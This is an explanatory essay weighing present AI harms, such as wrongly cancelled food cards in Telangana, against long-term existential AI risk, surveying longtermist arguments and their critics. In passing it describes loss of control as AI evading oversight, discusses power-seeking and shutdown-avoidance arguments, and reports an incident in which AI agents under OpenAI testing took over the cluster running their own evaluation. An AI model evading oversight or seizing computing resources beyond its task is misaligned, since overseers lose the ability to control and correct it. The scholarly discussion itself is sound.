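# Near-term and long-term AI risk: does one matter only for the sake of the other?

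## What the two kinds of risk are, and what "only instrumental" means

Near-term risk from artificial intelligence (AI), also called present harm, is damage from systems that already exist or will soon be in use, such as discrimination, fraud, surveillance and lost jobs. Long-term risk is the danger that much more capable AI causes human extinction or lasting damage to civilisation. Researchers in AI ethics mostly study present harms and injustice, while researchers in AI safety mostly study how more capable systems could fail.

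The two communities have argued since the mid-2010s about which danger deserves attention. Baum (2018), in *Reconciliation Between Factions Focused on Near-Term and Long-Term Artificial Intelligence*, called the factions "presentists" and "futurists". He counted Kate Crawford, then a researcher at Microsoft, among the presentists. She wrote in 2016 that fear of superhuman machines was a distraction from the sexism and racism already present in software. Some futurists hold that a danger to all of humanity is far more important than any present problem. This dispute over attention raises a question about value, which is whether one of the two concerns matters only because of the other.

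### A refused food card and a loss of control

Bismillah Bee, a 67-year-old widow in Hyderabad, in the Indian state of Telangana, peels garlic for a living. Poor families there can buy rice from the state at one rupee a kilogram, against a market price of about forty. Officials cancelled Bee's food card in 2016, and in 2021 they refused to renew it because a computer system called Samagra Vedika listed her husband, a rickshaw puller, as a car owner. The system combines records from as many as 30 government databases and uses machine learning to work out which records belong to the same person. It had matched her husband, Syed Ali, to a car owner named Syed Hyder Ali. According to the Pulitzer Center's *How an Algorithm Denied Food to Thousands of Poor in India's Telangana* (2024), Bee tracked down the car's real owner and officials conceded the mistake, but they then rejected her again, wrongly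 saying her income was too high. By January 2024 she had gone more than seven years without the subsidised food.

Nobody knows how many families are in her position. Telangana cancelled more than 1.86 million cards between 2014 and 2019. After India's Supreme Court ordered field checks, the state processed 205,734 re-verification requests by July 2022 and approved 15,471 (7.5 percent). That figure is a poor estimate of the overall error rate because it covers only people who asked for a new check, and some of the cancellations predate the system.

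South African courts are hearing a similar dispute on a larger scale, over a monthly grant that about 8.5 million people receive. People can apply only online, and their applications are checked against bank accounts and databases. The groups challenging the rules claim that database errors exclude 33 percent and that 99 percent of appeals fail, according to *SRD grant battle reaches Supreme Court of Appeal* (Roberts, 2026). A High Court judge ruled for them in January 2025. The appeal court heard the state's case in August 2026 and reserved judgment, according to allAfrica's *South Africa*.

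The feared catastrophe is loss of control. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), which more than 100 experts helped prepare, defines this as a situation in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. The systems would need both abilities that could undermine human control, such as evading oversight and carrying out long plans, and a tendency to use them that way. People would also have to deploy the systems where they had the opportunity to do so, for instance with access to energy grids or cloud computing. This definition focuses on systems that actively work around their overseers, while *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) also counts cases in which people cede control passively.

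Experts disagree widely about how likely this is. In February 2026 the *International AI Safety Report 2026* judged that existing systems lacked the necessary abilities but were improving. In November Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI on human feedback, told an audience in Toronto that he saw "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next 3 years". By takeover he meant that AI systems pursuing goals would run events on Earth, and that one person would have as little chance of stopping them as of stopping the US military (Wells, 2026, *Driverless*). He puts the chance at about 50% if companies build AI as fast as they can (Christiano and Wiblin, 2026, *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*). The evidence in that source includes an incident in which AI agents that OpenAI was testing took over the computing cluster running their own evaluation. A month before the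 Toronto lectures, *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) had found only "weak plausibility" for such scenarios, but judged this enough to justify continued monitoring and research.

### Four distinctions under one pair of words

Bee's case and a loss of control differ in several ways, and the words "near-term" and "long-term" don't distinguish between them. In *Beyond Near- and Long-Term*, Prunkl and Whittlestone (2020) collected definitions from the literature and found four dimensions in them, each a matter of degree: the AI's capabilities, when its impacts occur, how certain those impacts are, and how extreme they are.

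Another example shows why it helps to keep the four apart. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says that several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 because their tests could not rule out that the models would help novices make biological weapons. The AI already existed and could have caused harm within months, but that harm could also have been enormous.

| Dimension | Wrongly refused food card | AI help for a novice making a biological weapon | Loss of control |
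|---|---|---|---|
| Capabilities: how advanced is the AI? | A record-matching system in use since 2016 | General-purpose models on release in 2025 | More capable than the models of early 2026 |
| Impacts: when do the effects come? | At once | Soon, if anyone succeeds | In dispute: next year, much later or never |
| Certainty: how well do people understand the harm? | Individual cases well documented, total unknown | Uncertain: lack of materials and equipment may still stop a novice | Highly uncertain |
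| Extremity: how large is the harm? | Grave for each family, thousands of families | Potentially very many deaths | Up to human extinction |

Capabilities and impacts both concern time. Prunkl and Whittlestone suggest that certainty and extremity are better understood as motives. Some researchers want solid evidence behind their work, and others want to work on the risks that could do the most damage. These motives tend to conflict, because anyone looking for the largest effects usually has to accept more speculation. The biological weapon is near in time, extreme and moderately certain, so neither "near-term" nor "long-term" fits it.

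Conversely, simple systems available today can have effects that last for generations. An undated page from the University of Cambridge, *Why the AI impacts ecosystem must move beyond 'near-term' and 'long-term'*, warns that biased algorithms, unemployment and the growing power of technology companies could together lock in far more extreme inequality than exists now. Prunkl and Whittlestone argue that researchers overlook such questions when they assume that only advanced machines can have lasting effects.

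Blurring the dimensions has also led people to misunderstand one another's arguments. In 2016 the AI researcher Oren Etzioni disputed the philosopher Nick Bostrom's claim that superhuman AI could threaten humanity's existence, citing a survey in which experts did not expect such AI soon. Allan Dafoe and Stuart Russell replied that Bostrom's argument had never depended on an early date. Etzioni had answered a claim about extremity with an objection about timing. Ten years later, Christiano's forecast puts the same catastrophe within three years, so the label "long-term", though still used, does not reliably indicate when a risk might arise.

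People can also share a priority for different reasons. One researcher works on present harms because she thinks we owe more to people alive today than to people who will live later. Another does so because he expects advanced AI to be a long way off. A third thinks society should help its worst-off members first. Evidence that powerful AI is coming soon would give the second researcher a reason to change fields, but might not give the others one.

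### Near-term, medium-term and long-term AI

*Medium-Term Artificial Intelligence and Society* (Baum, 2020) defines the terms by the technology itself. It defines near-term AI as AI that already exists or is under development with a clear path to being built and deployed, so it needs no major research breakthrough. Long-term AI has at least human-level general intelligence, and medium-term AI is anything in between.

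The scheme defines near-term AI by feasibility and long-term AI by capability, and Baum's 2020 paper acknowledges that this makes the dates unclear. The US Air Force plans to fly its B-52H bomber through the 2050s. If it fitted the aircraft with 2020 algorithms and never replaced them, that near-term AI would be in use for three decades. Human-level AI might arrive within 25 years and still count as long-term. The boundaries also move, because Baum drew them from the standpoint of 2019 and 2020. General-purpose models that write working software and pass professional exams in law and medicine arguably had no clear path to deployment then, but they are near-term AI today.

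How Baum's comparison of impacts turns out depends partly on what one values and whom one counts, which no definition of the technology can settle. If each generation of AI affects only the society of its own time, the effects probably grow as the technology advances, and long-term AI has the largest. But if the effects of today's systems last, the comparison has to include them for every later period too, which makes near-term AI more important. If only people alive now count, near-term AI may matter most.

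### Value, existential risk and the people who count

Philosophers say that something has final value if it matters in itself, and instrumental value if it matters because of what it leads to. To call something "only instrumental" is to say that it has instrumental value but no final value. Money is the usual example, because a banknote that could never buy anything would be worth nothing to its owner. Many things have both kinds of value. Relief from hunger is good in itself, and it also keeps a person fit to work.

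An existential catastrophe is human extinction, or an outcome that permanently destroys most of humanity's potential, and an existential risk is a risk of such a catastrophe. Because the loss must be permanent, a war that killed a billion people would not qualify if civilisation recovered. A worldwide tyranny that nobody could ever overthrow might qualify, even if everyone survived its founding. Loss of control is therefore an existential risk only in its severe and lasting forms.

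How bad extinction would be depends partly on whether we count the people who would otherwise have lived later. On a person-affecting view, benefits and harms to people who exist or will exist anyway matter morally, but creating happy people has no moral weight. This is broader than the view that only people alive today matter, because it also includes a child who is certain to be born next year. Someone who holds this view can still regard extinction as a disaster for everyone who dies in it, but would not count the loss of the happy lives that would never begin.

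### Four claims that people run together

Arguments about how present harms and long-term risk are connected tend to slide between four separate claims.

The most sweeping reading of "only instrumental" is a claim about value, that present harms matter only through their effects on the far future. The closest philosophical view is strong longtermism, which holds that effects on the far future matter most in the most important decisions, though it does not strictly require that present harms matter only through those effects.

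This is different from the claim that *work* on present harms matters only as preparation for later dangers. A person could accept that Bee's hunger is bad in itself and still think that research on faulty matching systems deserves funding only for what it teaches about controlling more capable ones. In *Bridging near- and long-term concerns about AI*, Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2019) make the weaker and more plausible claim that research directions, policies and collaborations developed on present issues could significantly affect long-term outcomes. That gives people who care about the long term a reason to take an interest in present issues, without implying that it is their only reason.

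Another claim is that AI risk is temporary, because most of the danger comes while societies move from a world without advanced AI to one that has adapted to it. This is a forecast of how long the danger will last, and it does not settle why the danger is worth worrying about.

Finally, some people claim that warnings of catastrophe serve other ends, such as drawing attention away from harms for which companies are already responsible. Crawford's charge of distraction is partly a claim of this kind, although a warning can distract people without anyone intending it to. Conversely, Baum's 2020 paper discusses whether AI companies might promote doubt about AI risks to avoid regulation, as tobacco companies did with cancer. Both claims are about the people who speak and the effects of what they say.

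None of the four entails any of the others. An AI safety researcher might believe that the dangerous period will end within twenty years and reject everything else on the list. A critic of the AI industry might believe that executives talk about extinction to make their products look impressive, and also that extinction is a real possibility.

### Removing the link

We can test a claim that one thing matters only for the sake of another by imagining that the supposed link between them is absent, with everything else unchanged, and asking whether any reason for concern about the first remains.

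Suppose Bee's food card sets no precedent, has no effect on how anyone governs later systems, and makes no other difference after her lifetime. She still pays forty rupees for rice that should cost her one. That is a reason for concern, so her case does not matter only because of its effects on the far future. Anyone who disagrees would have to say that her hardship does not count at all.

The test can come out either way when it is applied to work rather than to harm. Repairing Samagra Vedika would restore food to families who are entitled to it, even if nothing learned from the repair helped with more advanced AI. But suppose a researcher plants a harmless flaw in a small laboratory model to see whether a proposed safeguard detects it. That work is only preparation, because nobody suffers from the flaw and the experiment would have no point if nothing learned from it applied to other systems.

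A danger can matter even if it is temporary. If it ends in ten years, a catastrophe in the ninth year would still kill just as many people, and families who went hungry in the meantime would not get those meals back. A short duration can reduce the total harm, and it affects when precautions are worth taking. The danger also doesn't depend on the motives of the people warning about it. If nobody gained money, influence or favourable laws from warning about AI, the machines could still do the same things. Ulterior motives are a good reason to check a speaker's evidence more carefully.

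### Only instrumental, mainly instrumental, outweighed

The test shows whether a reason remains, but not how large it is. To represent size, let the importance of a concern be *F* + *I*, where *F* is its final value and *I* is the value it has through its effects on the far future.

- **Only instrumental:** *F* = 0 and *I* = 90. Remove the link and nothing is left.
- **Mainly instrumental:** *F* = 10 and *I* = 90. Remove the link and 10 is left. Most of the importance came from the far future, but not all of it.
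- **Outweighed:** *F* = 100 and *I* = 0, while some rival concern is worth 1,000. Removing the link changes nothing, because there was no link. The concern matters entirely for its own sake and still loses the comparison.

People often state the first of these when their argument supports only the last. Baum traces the futurists' ethics to a principle of equality. If every life counts the same, and far more people may live in the future than are alive now, then actions that shape the whole future seem to matter most. He points out the irony that the same principle underlies opposition to racial bias. Anyone who argues from this principle must also give Bee's life full weight. They may conclude that other things outweigh her hardship, but not that her hardship matters only instrumentally.

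The distinction may make no practical difference when there is one budget and one best use for it, since a funder who thinks present harms are outweighed and a funder who thinks they don't matter in themselves will both spend the money elsewhere. The two disagree when a remedy takes nothing away from the rival cause. For example, sending an official to look at Bee's three-room house takes no researcher away from the study of advanced AI. The first funder has a reason to want that visit, but the second has one only if the visit helps the far future.

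## The argument that present harms matter mainly through the far future

Strong longtermists, who put effects on the far future first in the most important decisions, sometimes sound dismissive of the present. In *The Moral Case for Long-Term Thinking*, Greaves, MacAskill and Thornley (2021) write, "Short-term effects matter, but they matter primarily as mediators of long-term effects." Their argument supports the conclusion that Bismillah Bee's hardship counts in full and that other things count for much more. Read literally, however, the quoted sentence means that her missing rice is important mostly because of what it might do to people living more than a century from now.

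### A very large future

The argument starts from an estimate of how many people will live in the future. Earth should stay habitable for about another billion years, or ten million centuries. If ten billion people lived in each century, there would be 10¹⁷ future people. Greaves and colleagues assume only a 0.1% chance that humanity lasts that long, because they think it would be overconfident to be more than 99.9% sure that it won't. Multiplying 10¹⁷ by that chance gives an expected future population of 10¹⁴, or 100 trillion, which is more than 10,000 times the number of people alive today.

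An expected number is an average of the possibilities, weighted by probability, not a forecast. On these figures, humanity has a 99.9% chance of falling short of the billion years. The authors still consider the estimate cautious because it leaves out space settlement, but critics reply that dangers in later centuries would make the expected number much smaller.

To this they add a moral premise: all the consequences of our actions matter, and their importance doesn't depend on when they happen. Greaves and colleagues imagine a choice between sparing one person torture in a decade's time and sparing two people torture in a century's time, with nothing else at stake. It seems clear that you should help the two. Economists call the opposite attitude pure time preference, which means valuing a good thing less just because it comes later. (Preferring a pound today to a pound in ten years is different,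 because we expect to be richer in ten years and to need the pound less.)

The longtermist conclusion depends heavily on this premise. In a 2019 draft of *The Case for Strong Longtermism*, Greaves and MacAskill consider discounting well-being by 1% a year. Even if a constant population lived happily forever, well-being after the first hundred years would then make up little more than a third of the total. Few moral philosophers defend such a discount, but there are other ways to give the present more weight. Floris (2026) argues that people in the distant future already have rights, but less stringent ones than people alive today. That position is compatible with moderate longtermism but not with strong longtermism.

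### Effects that don't fade

The size of the future gives us reason to act only if we can predictably change it. Most of our actions seem to have effects that fade or that nobody can foresee. Greaves and colleagues respond by comparing the world to a golf ball on a windy putting green. The wind blows the ball back and forth, so it is hard to predict where it will be later from where it is now. But if it drops into a hole, it stays there. They call a condition that lasts in this way a persistent state, and extinction is the clearest example. Anyone who can change the odds of the world entering such a state can affect the far future without predicting its details.

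*The Case for Strong Longtermism* (Greaves and MacAskill 2021), a later and more careful version of the argument, describes two ways advanced AI could produce a persistent state. An AI system could take over and permanently suppress or eliminate humanity. Or an authoritarian government could take control first, use AI police and soldiers to make rebellion impossible, and hand power to an AI successor that keeps enforcing its ideology. Because software can be copied indefinitely, neither the AI system nor the AI successor would need to die.

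The AI examples also avoid a difficulty about population. On a person-affecting view, extinction doesn't harm the people who would never be born. But a world under AI control might still contain enormous numbers of people or conscious machines, and on most person-affecting views it matters whether their lives go well or badly. Only the narrowest versions rule out comparing two futures that contain different people.

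### The sum

Greaves and colleagues suppose that £1 billion of grants could reduce the chance of an AI catastrophe by 0.001%, or one in 100,000, where the catastrophe would make humanity's future nearly worthless. The calculation then goes as follows:

- One hundred-thousandth of 10¹⁴ expected lives is 10⁹, so £1 billion does as much good as saving a billion lives.
- That is one life for each pound, so a donation of £10,000 does as much good as saving 10,000 lives.
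- The best charities that help people in the short term save about 4 lives for £10,000.

The long-term donation does 2,500 times as much good. It would still do as much good as the other donation if the £1 billion reduced the risk by only four in a billion, or if the expected future population were 40 billion instead of 100 trillion, which is just four centuries at ten billion people per century.

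Greaves and MacAskill get the figure of 0.001% by multiplying two guesses. The first is that the chance of an AI catastrophe in the coming century is at least 0.1%, which is well below the median answer of 5% in a survey of AI researchers. The second is that $1 billion of well-chosen spending would have at least a 1% chance of preventing a catastrophe that would otherwise happen. They acknowledge that there is no hard quantitative evidence for the second guess.

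They then compare several ways of spending $100, using three estimates of how many people will live in the future. The largest, 10²⁴, takes seriously the possibility of space settlement and conscious machines. The middle one, 10¹⁸, requires only a one-in-a-billion chance that humanity spreads through the solar system. The smallest, 10¹⁴, assumes that humanity stays on Earth. Their benchmark is providing insecticide-treated bednets to prevent malaria, which saves a life for about $4,000, or 0.025 lives per $100.

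| Use of $100 | Lives saved if 10²⁴ people are to come | If 10¹⁸ | If 10¹⁴ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bednets (near-future benefit only) | 0.025 | 0.025 | 0.025 |
| Asteroid tracking already completed | 500 million | 500 | 0.05 |
| Finding the remaining large asteroids | 300,000 | 0.3 | 0.00003 |
| Preparing for pandemics | 200 million | 200 | 0.02 |
| AI safety and policy | 1 trillion | 1 million | 100 |

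On the smallest estimate of the future population, new asteroid work does far less good per dollar than bednets, and pandemic work does slightly less. AI work does 4,000 times as much good as bednets. So for people who are skeptical about settling the galaxy, the case for spending on the far future rests almost entirely on AI, where the estimates have the least evidence behind them.

### From "tie-breakers" to the most important decisions

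The wording of the claim changed between versions. In 2019 Greaves and MacAskill wrote that, in "a wide class of decision situations", the best option is nearly always one of the few with the best effects on the very long-run future. They concluded that people comparing actions can often begin by ignoring all effects in the first 100 or even 1,000 years, and they described short-run effects as "little more than tie-breakers".

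In the 2021 version, Greaves and MacAskill dropped that remark and narrowed the claim to the most important decisions facing people today. They say that in those decisions, every option that is close to the best overall is also close to the best for the far future, and does much more good in the far future than in the near future. They don't regard the available near-future benefits as "small in any absolute sense", only as small compared with the far-future ones. The chapter has since appeared in Greaves, Barrett and Thorstad's *Essays on Longtermism* (2025), and in a sentence that Floris quotes from it, Greaves and MacAskill still call impact on the far future the most important feature of our actions today.

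The narrower claim covers a society or donor free to spend money on any cause, and a person choosing a career. It doesn't cover more ordinary choices, such as an official in Hyderabad deciding whether to renew a food card, though Greaves and MacAskill think it is possible, "but far from obvious", that far-future effects dominate those too.

The argument so far concerns which option is *better*, not what anyone has a duty to do. If a child asks you to wade into a pond to fetch her football, it might be better to do it, but you do nothing wrong by refusing. If she is drowning, you must go in. Greaves and colleagues explain the difference by the stakes. They hold that you must take an action when its effects are much better than those of the alternatives and it requires little more sacrifice. They think that giving to long-term causes resembles the drowning case. Peter Singer devised that case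 in 1972 to argue for famine relief, and the same principle still requires anyone with no far better use for the money to give it to famine relief. Greaves and MacAskill also exclude choices that would break serious moral constraints, so their argument doesn't permit atrocities for the sake of the future.

### Outweighed, or a means to something else?

The longtermists' own premises imply that present suffering matters for its own sake. If the date of a harm doesn't affect how much it matters, then a hungry week in 2026 matters as much as a hungry week in 3026. The 4 lives in the sum must also count, or there would be nothing to compare with the 10,000. The "tie-breakers" remark also depends on this, because something with no value of its own could not break a tie.

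The sum shows that present harms are outweighed. It gives £10,000 of bednets a final value *F* of 4, but gives no figure for *I*, their value through the far future, because Greaves and MacAskill deliberately leave out any long-run effects of bednets. They allow that bednets might also be the best thing for the far future, but they think this "surprising and suspicious convergence", in another writer's phrase, is unlikely.

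The "mediators" sentence makes the further claim that *I* is larger than *F* for short-term effects in general, which the comparison between bednets and AI safety can't establish. An umbrella is worth less than a house, but that doesn't mean its value comes from what it does for the house. To show that Bee's hunger matters mainly through the far future, a longtermist would have to show that feeding her can be expected to do more good after 2126 than before.

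Critics sometimes treat the stronger reading as the longtermist position. Curran (2022), in *Longtermism, aggregation, and catastrophic risk*, writes that even when a long-term programme substantially helps people in need now, longtermism would justify it by its value in the far future, not by that help. This description fits the "mediators" sentence well, but on the argument's premises, the help to people now would also be part of the justification, even if a tiny part.

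Someone with £10,000 to give away would give it to AI safety on either reading. The two readings lead to different choices only when helping people now takes nothing away from the future, as when two AI projects are expected to do equal good for the future and one of them also fixes a faulty benefits system.

### How often the far future dominates

In *The scope of longtermism*, Thorstad (2021) examines how many decisions the longtermist argument covers. He calls an option "swamping" if its expected long-term benefits exceed the short-term effects of any available option. He accepts that such options may exist but argues that they are much rarer than longtermists tend to suppose.

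Part of his evidence comes from economists and historians who study which past events had lasting effects. American bombing devastated parts of Japan and Vietnam, but half a century later, researchers found no statistically significant differences in population, poverty or consumption between the most and least bombed areas. Hiroshima and Nagasaki had regained their pre-war populations by the mid-1950s. Researchers have found some apparent exceptions, such as lower social trust in the African regions that the slave trade hit hardest. But several of these findings are disputed, and most of the events also had enormous effects at the time. The slave trade killed and enslaved millions of people, so it would have mattered even without its later effects.

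Even when effects last, good and bad possibilities may cancel out. Rome's destruction of Carthage changed the course of Western history, and we still can't say whether that was for the better. The few studies that have tested forecasts made 20 or 30 years ahead had mixed results, and Thorstad knows of none that test forecasts over centuries outside narrow scientific fields.

The later journal version of Thorstad, in *The scope of longtermism*, includes a simple model of how this should affect our estimates. Suppose that before seeing any forecast we expect an action's long-term value to be zero, give or take, with variance σ²ᵤ. A forecast *s* is the true value plus random error with variance σ²ₑ. If both follow a bell curve, our best estimate after seeing the forecast is *D* × *s*, where

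*D* = 1 / (1 + σ²ₑ/σ²ᵤ).

If the error variance is 99 times the prior variance, *D* is one hundredth, and a forecast of 10,000 lives saved shrinks to 100. To shrink it to the 4 lives saved by bednets, the error variance would have to be about 2,500 times the prior variance, which is possible for forecasts over thousands of years. The result also depends on assuming a bell curve, which makes very large effects almost impossible from the outset. A longtermist would say that a bell curve is the wrong shape for extinction, which either happens or doesn't.

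Thorstad uses childhood blindness as an example of an ordinary present harm. The philosopher Nick Beckstead had suggested that the long-term benefits of preventing it, such as faster economic development, might exceed the benefit to the children of being able to see. Thorstad replies that if an atomic bomb often has no lasting effect on a city's economy, one child's sight is unlikely to have one on a nation's. That child might also grow up to do harm. So most of the expected value of treating her comes from her being able to see. Similarly, the main foreseeable effect of restoring Bee's card is that she eats better. If Thorstad is right, then for most present harms the final value is larger than the value through the far future, and the "mediators" sentence is false of them.

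Thorstad treats asteroid tracking as a case where longtermism may hold, because astronomers can make reliable forecasts over long periods and extinction would certainly be permanent. His figures are a $70 million survey, one impact by a kilometre-wide asteroid every 6,000 centuries, and a one-in-a-million chance that such an impact would end humanity. With 10¹³ expected future people, he gets a cost of about $7 per life saved. But that result leaves out the one-in-6,000 chance of an impact in any given century. Including it raises the cost to about $42,000, which is more than it costs to save a life with bednets. With a hundred times as many future people, the cost falls to about $420, so even this favourable case depends on which estimate of the future population one accepts.

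Longtermists can concede most of this. Greaves and Tarsney (2023) note in *Minimal and Expansive Longtermism* that the standard case concerns a small set of risks and a small set of choices. Those few choices are still important. A donor who can give to anything can always give to AI safety, and the argument works for that donor if even one option has far-future benefits that exceed everything else. If no existing project qualifies, Greaves and MacAskill suggest paying for research to find one, or saving the money until one appears. Thorstad's objection is therefore stronger against the claim about why present harms matter than against the claim about where a donor should give.

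### Guesses and very small probabilities

Greaves and MacAskill name three weak points in their own case: the cost-effectiveness figures, our ignorance of the far future, and the reliance on very small probabilities.

To illustrate our ignorance about the distant future, the authors imagine people in the Middle Ages who wanted to improve it. They might have tried to spread Christianity, perhaps by force, and would probably never have thought of speeding up the scientific revolution. We could be just as badly mistaken. The authors reply that we can only act on the evidence we have, and that it would be too pessimistic to think AI safety research is as likely to make AI more dangerous as safer. This is a reasonable argument about the direction of the research's effect, but it doesn't establish the size.

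Critics can most strongly challenge the estimated size of the far-future benefit. Greaves and MacAskill work out what a sceptic would have to believe to favour bednets. If the chance of AI catastrophe were 0.001%, and $1 billion would prevent only 0.001% of such catastrophes, then $100 would save 0.001 lives on the smallest estimate of the future population, fewer than the same money would save through bednets. They call this combination of beliefs unreasonable but admit that the question is contentious. Anyone who holds those beliefs can accept both premises of strong longtermism and still buy bednets.

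The problem of small probabilities is clearest for a single donor. If £1 billion reduces the risk by one in 100,000, then £10,000 has a one-in-ten-billion chance of preventing the catastrophe. Otherwise it achieves nothing, and the 4 people bednets would have saved die. Many people feel that it can't be wrong to save the 4. Philosophers use "fanaticism" for the opposite view, that a large enough benefit justifies giving up a near-certain good for almost any chance of getting it, however small.

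Greaves and MacAskill consider this one of the most plausible ways for their argument to fail. They offer two replies. The first is that theories that avoid fanaticism also have strange implications, since at some point they rule out accepting a very slightly smaller chance of success, however large the prize offered in return. The second is that the probabilities aren't so small for a whole society. People wear helmets to guard against the one-in-a-million risk of death from cycling 35 miles, and one in 100,000 is ten times that. The second reply is a better defence of government spending than of the £10,000 donation.

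### Adding up tiny claims

Even if the far future contains most of the value at stake, it may not follow that we should put it first. Curran (2025), in *Longtermism and aggregation*, grants that long-term projects usually do more good in expectation but denies that we have a duty to choose them. On her account, choosing them may not even be permissible.

She asks us to imagine Arthur, a philanthropist who can fund either a medical treatment or AI security research. The treatment is for ten patients who will certainly die without it and almost certainly live with it. The research would halve a one-in-a-million risk of a fatal AI catastrophe in a country of 100 million people. In expectation, the research would save 50 lives and the treatment about ten.

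Choosing the research means adding up 100 million very small claims until they outweigh ten very large ones, and Curran thinks there is good reason not to do this. Suppose an unconscious man is lying on a railway track, and stopping the train to save him would make its passengers late. You must stop it however many passengers there are, because he would otherwise lose his life and nobody experiences the sum of the delays.

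Some philosophers reject adding up different people's claims. Others allow it when the smaller claims are strong enough to be relevant to the larger one, so they might let us save ten people from paralysis instead of one from death. Curran tests relevance by asking whether a person could refuse the smaller burden when accepting it would spare someone else the larger one. If a child is choking across a road, and crossing carries a tiny risk that a car will kill you, you still have to cross. So a tiny risk of death isn't relevant to a near-certain death, and the 100 million claims can't be added together to outweigh the ten.

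A defender of the research might answer that we should look at who will actually die, not at each person's small risk. This would work if the risks were independent, because Arthur could then expect about 50 people to die without his help. But with an AI catastrophe, either everyone in the country dies or nobody does. If Arthur treats the ten patients, almost certainly no one will die as a result, so if he does the research instead, he can't tell the ten that he let them die to save 50 others.

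Greaves and MacAskill reply to such objections with cases where we seem to have duties even though the benefit to each person is tiny, such as a Briton deciding whether to fight in the Second World War or a citizen deciding whether to vote. In a footnote they concede that none of these people has to pass up a chance to save many identified lives, which is what Arthur would be doing. Curran recognises that her reasoning would also count against much of what societies do to prepare for natural disasters. She finds that hard to accept, and suggests that there may be no moral theory under which we should save the man on the track and may also guard against catastrophes.

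Her argument depends on how much a project reduces the risk, and hardly at all on when the victims live. The people in Arthur's example are already alive. If Paul Christiano is right that the chance of an AI takeover is about 50% when companies build as fast as they can, then a treaty that reduced it to 40% would give every living person a far stronger claim than a one-in-two-million chance would. Curran's objection is strong against marginal donations, where each person's share of the benefit is tiny, but has much less force against a measure like this treaty.

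### If catastrophe is less likely

Much of the longtermist case depends on AI, so doubts about an AI catastrophe also affect how the far future compares with the present. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, criticizes one of the two main arguments for expecting such a catastrophe. According to that argument, power is useful for almost any goal, so AI systems with many different goals will seek it and end up disempowering humanity.

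Thorstad separates claims that people often treat as one. Power may help an AI reach its goals, but it doesn't follow that the AI will pursue power, still less that it will do so to the point of permanently disempowering everyone. Money would help most of us reach our goals, yet few of us would rob a bank even if we could get away with it, because we care about other things too.

Defenders of the argument often point out that training can give AI systems the wrong goals. For example, an agent trained to open chests with keys learned to collect keys and ignore the chests. Thorstad answers that the known cases are mild and mostly involve very simple systems. He asked GPT-4o to imagine that it was a superintelligence told to cure cancer as fast as possible, and then asked whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up the research. It refused and gave sensible moral reasons.

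He also examines a theorem by Alexander Turner and colleagues, which shows that under most ways of reassigning an agent's values among outcomes, the agent does better by keeping its options open than by being shut down. Thorstad objects that an agent's values aren't assigned at random. Most ways of reassigning his own values would lead him to rob old ladies, he says, but that doesn't make him likely to do it.

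Thorstad concludes that if leading arguments for existential risk fail, work on other causes may become relatively more attractive. He mentions poverty, global health and climate change, and says that such a failure could also affect whether immediate harms from AI should take priority over distant ones.

How much this changes the calculation depends on how far it should lower the probability of catastrophe. With 10¹⁴ people to come, AI safety beats bednets by a factor of 4,000. If nothing else changed, the chance of catastrophe would have to fall from 0.1% to one in four million for the two to be equal. Showing that an argument for catastrophe is unproven doesn't justify a probability that low. Thorstad's paper deals with AI systems that seek power for themselves, so it leaves open the danger of a dictator who uses AI to stay in power forever. A model's answer to a question about tumours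 is weak evidence of how an AI agent behaves when given a task and the means to carry it out. The agents that took over a computing cluster during OpenAI's tests are at least some evidence on the other side.

The other guess in the calculation, how much $1 billion could achieve, may be more open to doubt. When Greaves and MacAskill made it, the only major foundation with AI risk as a key focus was spending less than $30 million a year on it, and they called this neglect crucial to their argument. According to Thorstad, the Future of Life Institute alone received more than $600 million in 2024 for work on existential risk from AI. If the best projects now find funding easily, the next donation will achieve less than the 2021 figures suggest.

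Either change would make present harms a higher priority without making them any worse. Bee's hunger would matter as much as before, but the case for spending the money elsewhere would be weaker. If relieving her hunger mattered only as a means to a better far future, doubts about AI catastrophe would give us no reason to do that instead.

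## The argument that AI risk belongs to a passing period

Greaves and MacAskill's calculations depend on a future with a very large number of people. If humanity survives advanced AI but goes on facing dangers just as great, most of those people will never live, and preventing one catastrophe achieves much less than the calculations imply. Many people who worry about AI think instead that humanity is in an unusually dangerous period and will be safe for a very long time if it gets through. On this view, the danger from AI is more important to avoid because it is temporary.

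### Risks that build up and risks run once

In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, Nick Bostrom distinguished state risks from step risks. A state risk comes from being in a certain condition, and it builds up for as long as the condition lasts. Asteroids pose a state risk because the longer people go without a way to deflect them, the more likely it is that a large one will hit Earth. A step risk comes from moving from one condition to another. Toby Ord, an Oxford philosopher, calls this a transition risk in *The Precipice* (2020). The EA Forum's *State vs. step risk*, a reference entry on a discussion site for effective altruists, suggests that AI is perhaps the clearest example of a step risk.

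Suppose a state risk has a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe each year. The chance that it has caused one is about 10% after a decade and 63% after a century. A transition with a 10% chance of catastrophe is about as dangerous as a decade of the state risk, but its total stays at 10% after the transition ends.

People usually class advanced AI as a transition risk because they expect the greatest danger when someone first builds systems able to overpower humanity. If those systems turn out to be safe, the danger may not come back. Nuclear weapons are different, because each year that countries keep them brings another chance of war.

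The distinction between passing and recurring dangers matters for long-range forecasts. The Stern Review, a British government report on the economics of climate change, assumed a 0.1% chance of extinction each year. At that rate, humanity has a 90% chance of surviving a century but less than one chance in 22,000 of surviving 10,000 years. *Extinction risk and longtermism*, a reply to Thorstad, argues that the 10,000-year figure is far too low, partly because it assumes that every danger recurs each year.

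The distinction between state risks and transition risks also affects whether to hurry. A state risk gives us a reason to leave the dangerous condition as soon as possible. With a transition risk, the best time to make the transition depends on what we could do to make it safer, so there is no general reason to go sooner or later.

### The time of perils

The astronomer Carl Sagan imagined that on many planets, intelligent life appears, discovers science, and quickly gains the means to destroy itself. Some civilisations learn to limit what they do with this power and "safely pass through the time of perils", and the others perish. Philosophers now use "time of perils" for the hypothesis that existential risk is high today but will fall to a very low level if humanity survives the next few centuries.

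Ord defends a version of this argument. In an interview with Andy Fitch, he said he believed the present period is the most dangerous humanity will ever face. He dates its start to the atomic bomb, when human-made risks first exceeded natural ones. He hopes it will end in what he calls existential security, where humanity has dealt with the current risks and has lasting safeguards against new ones.

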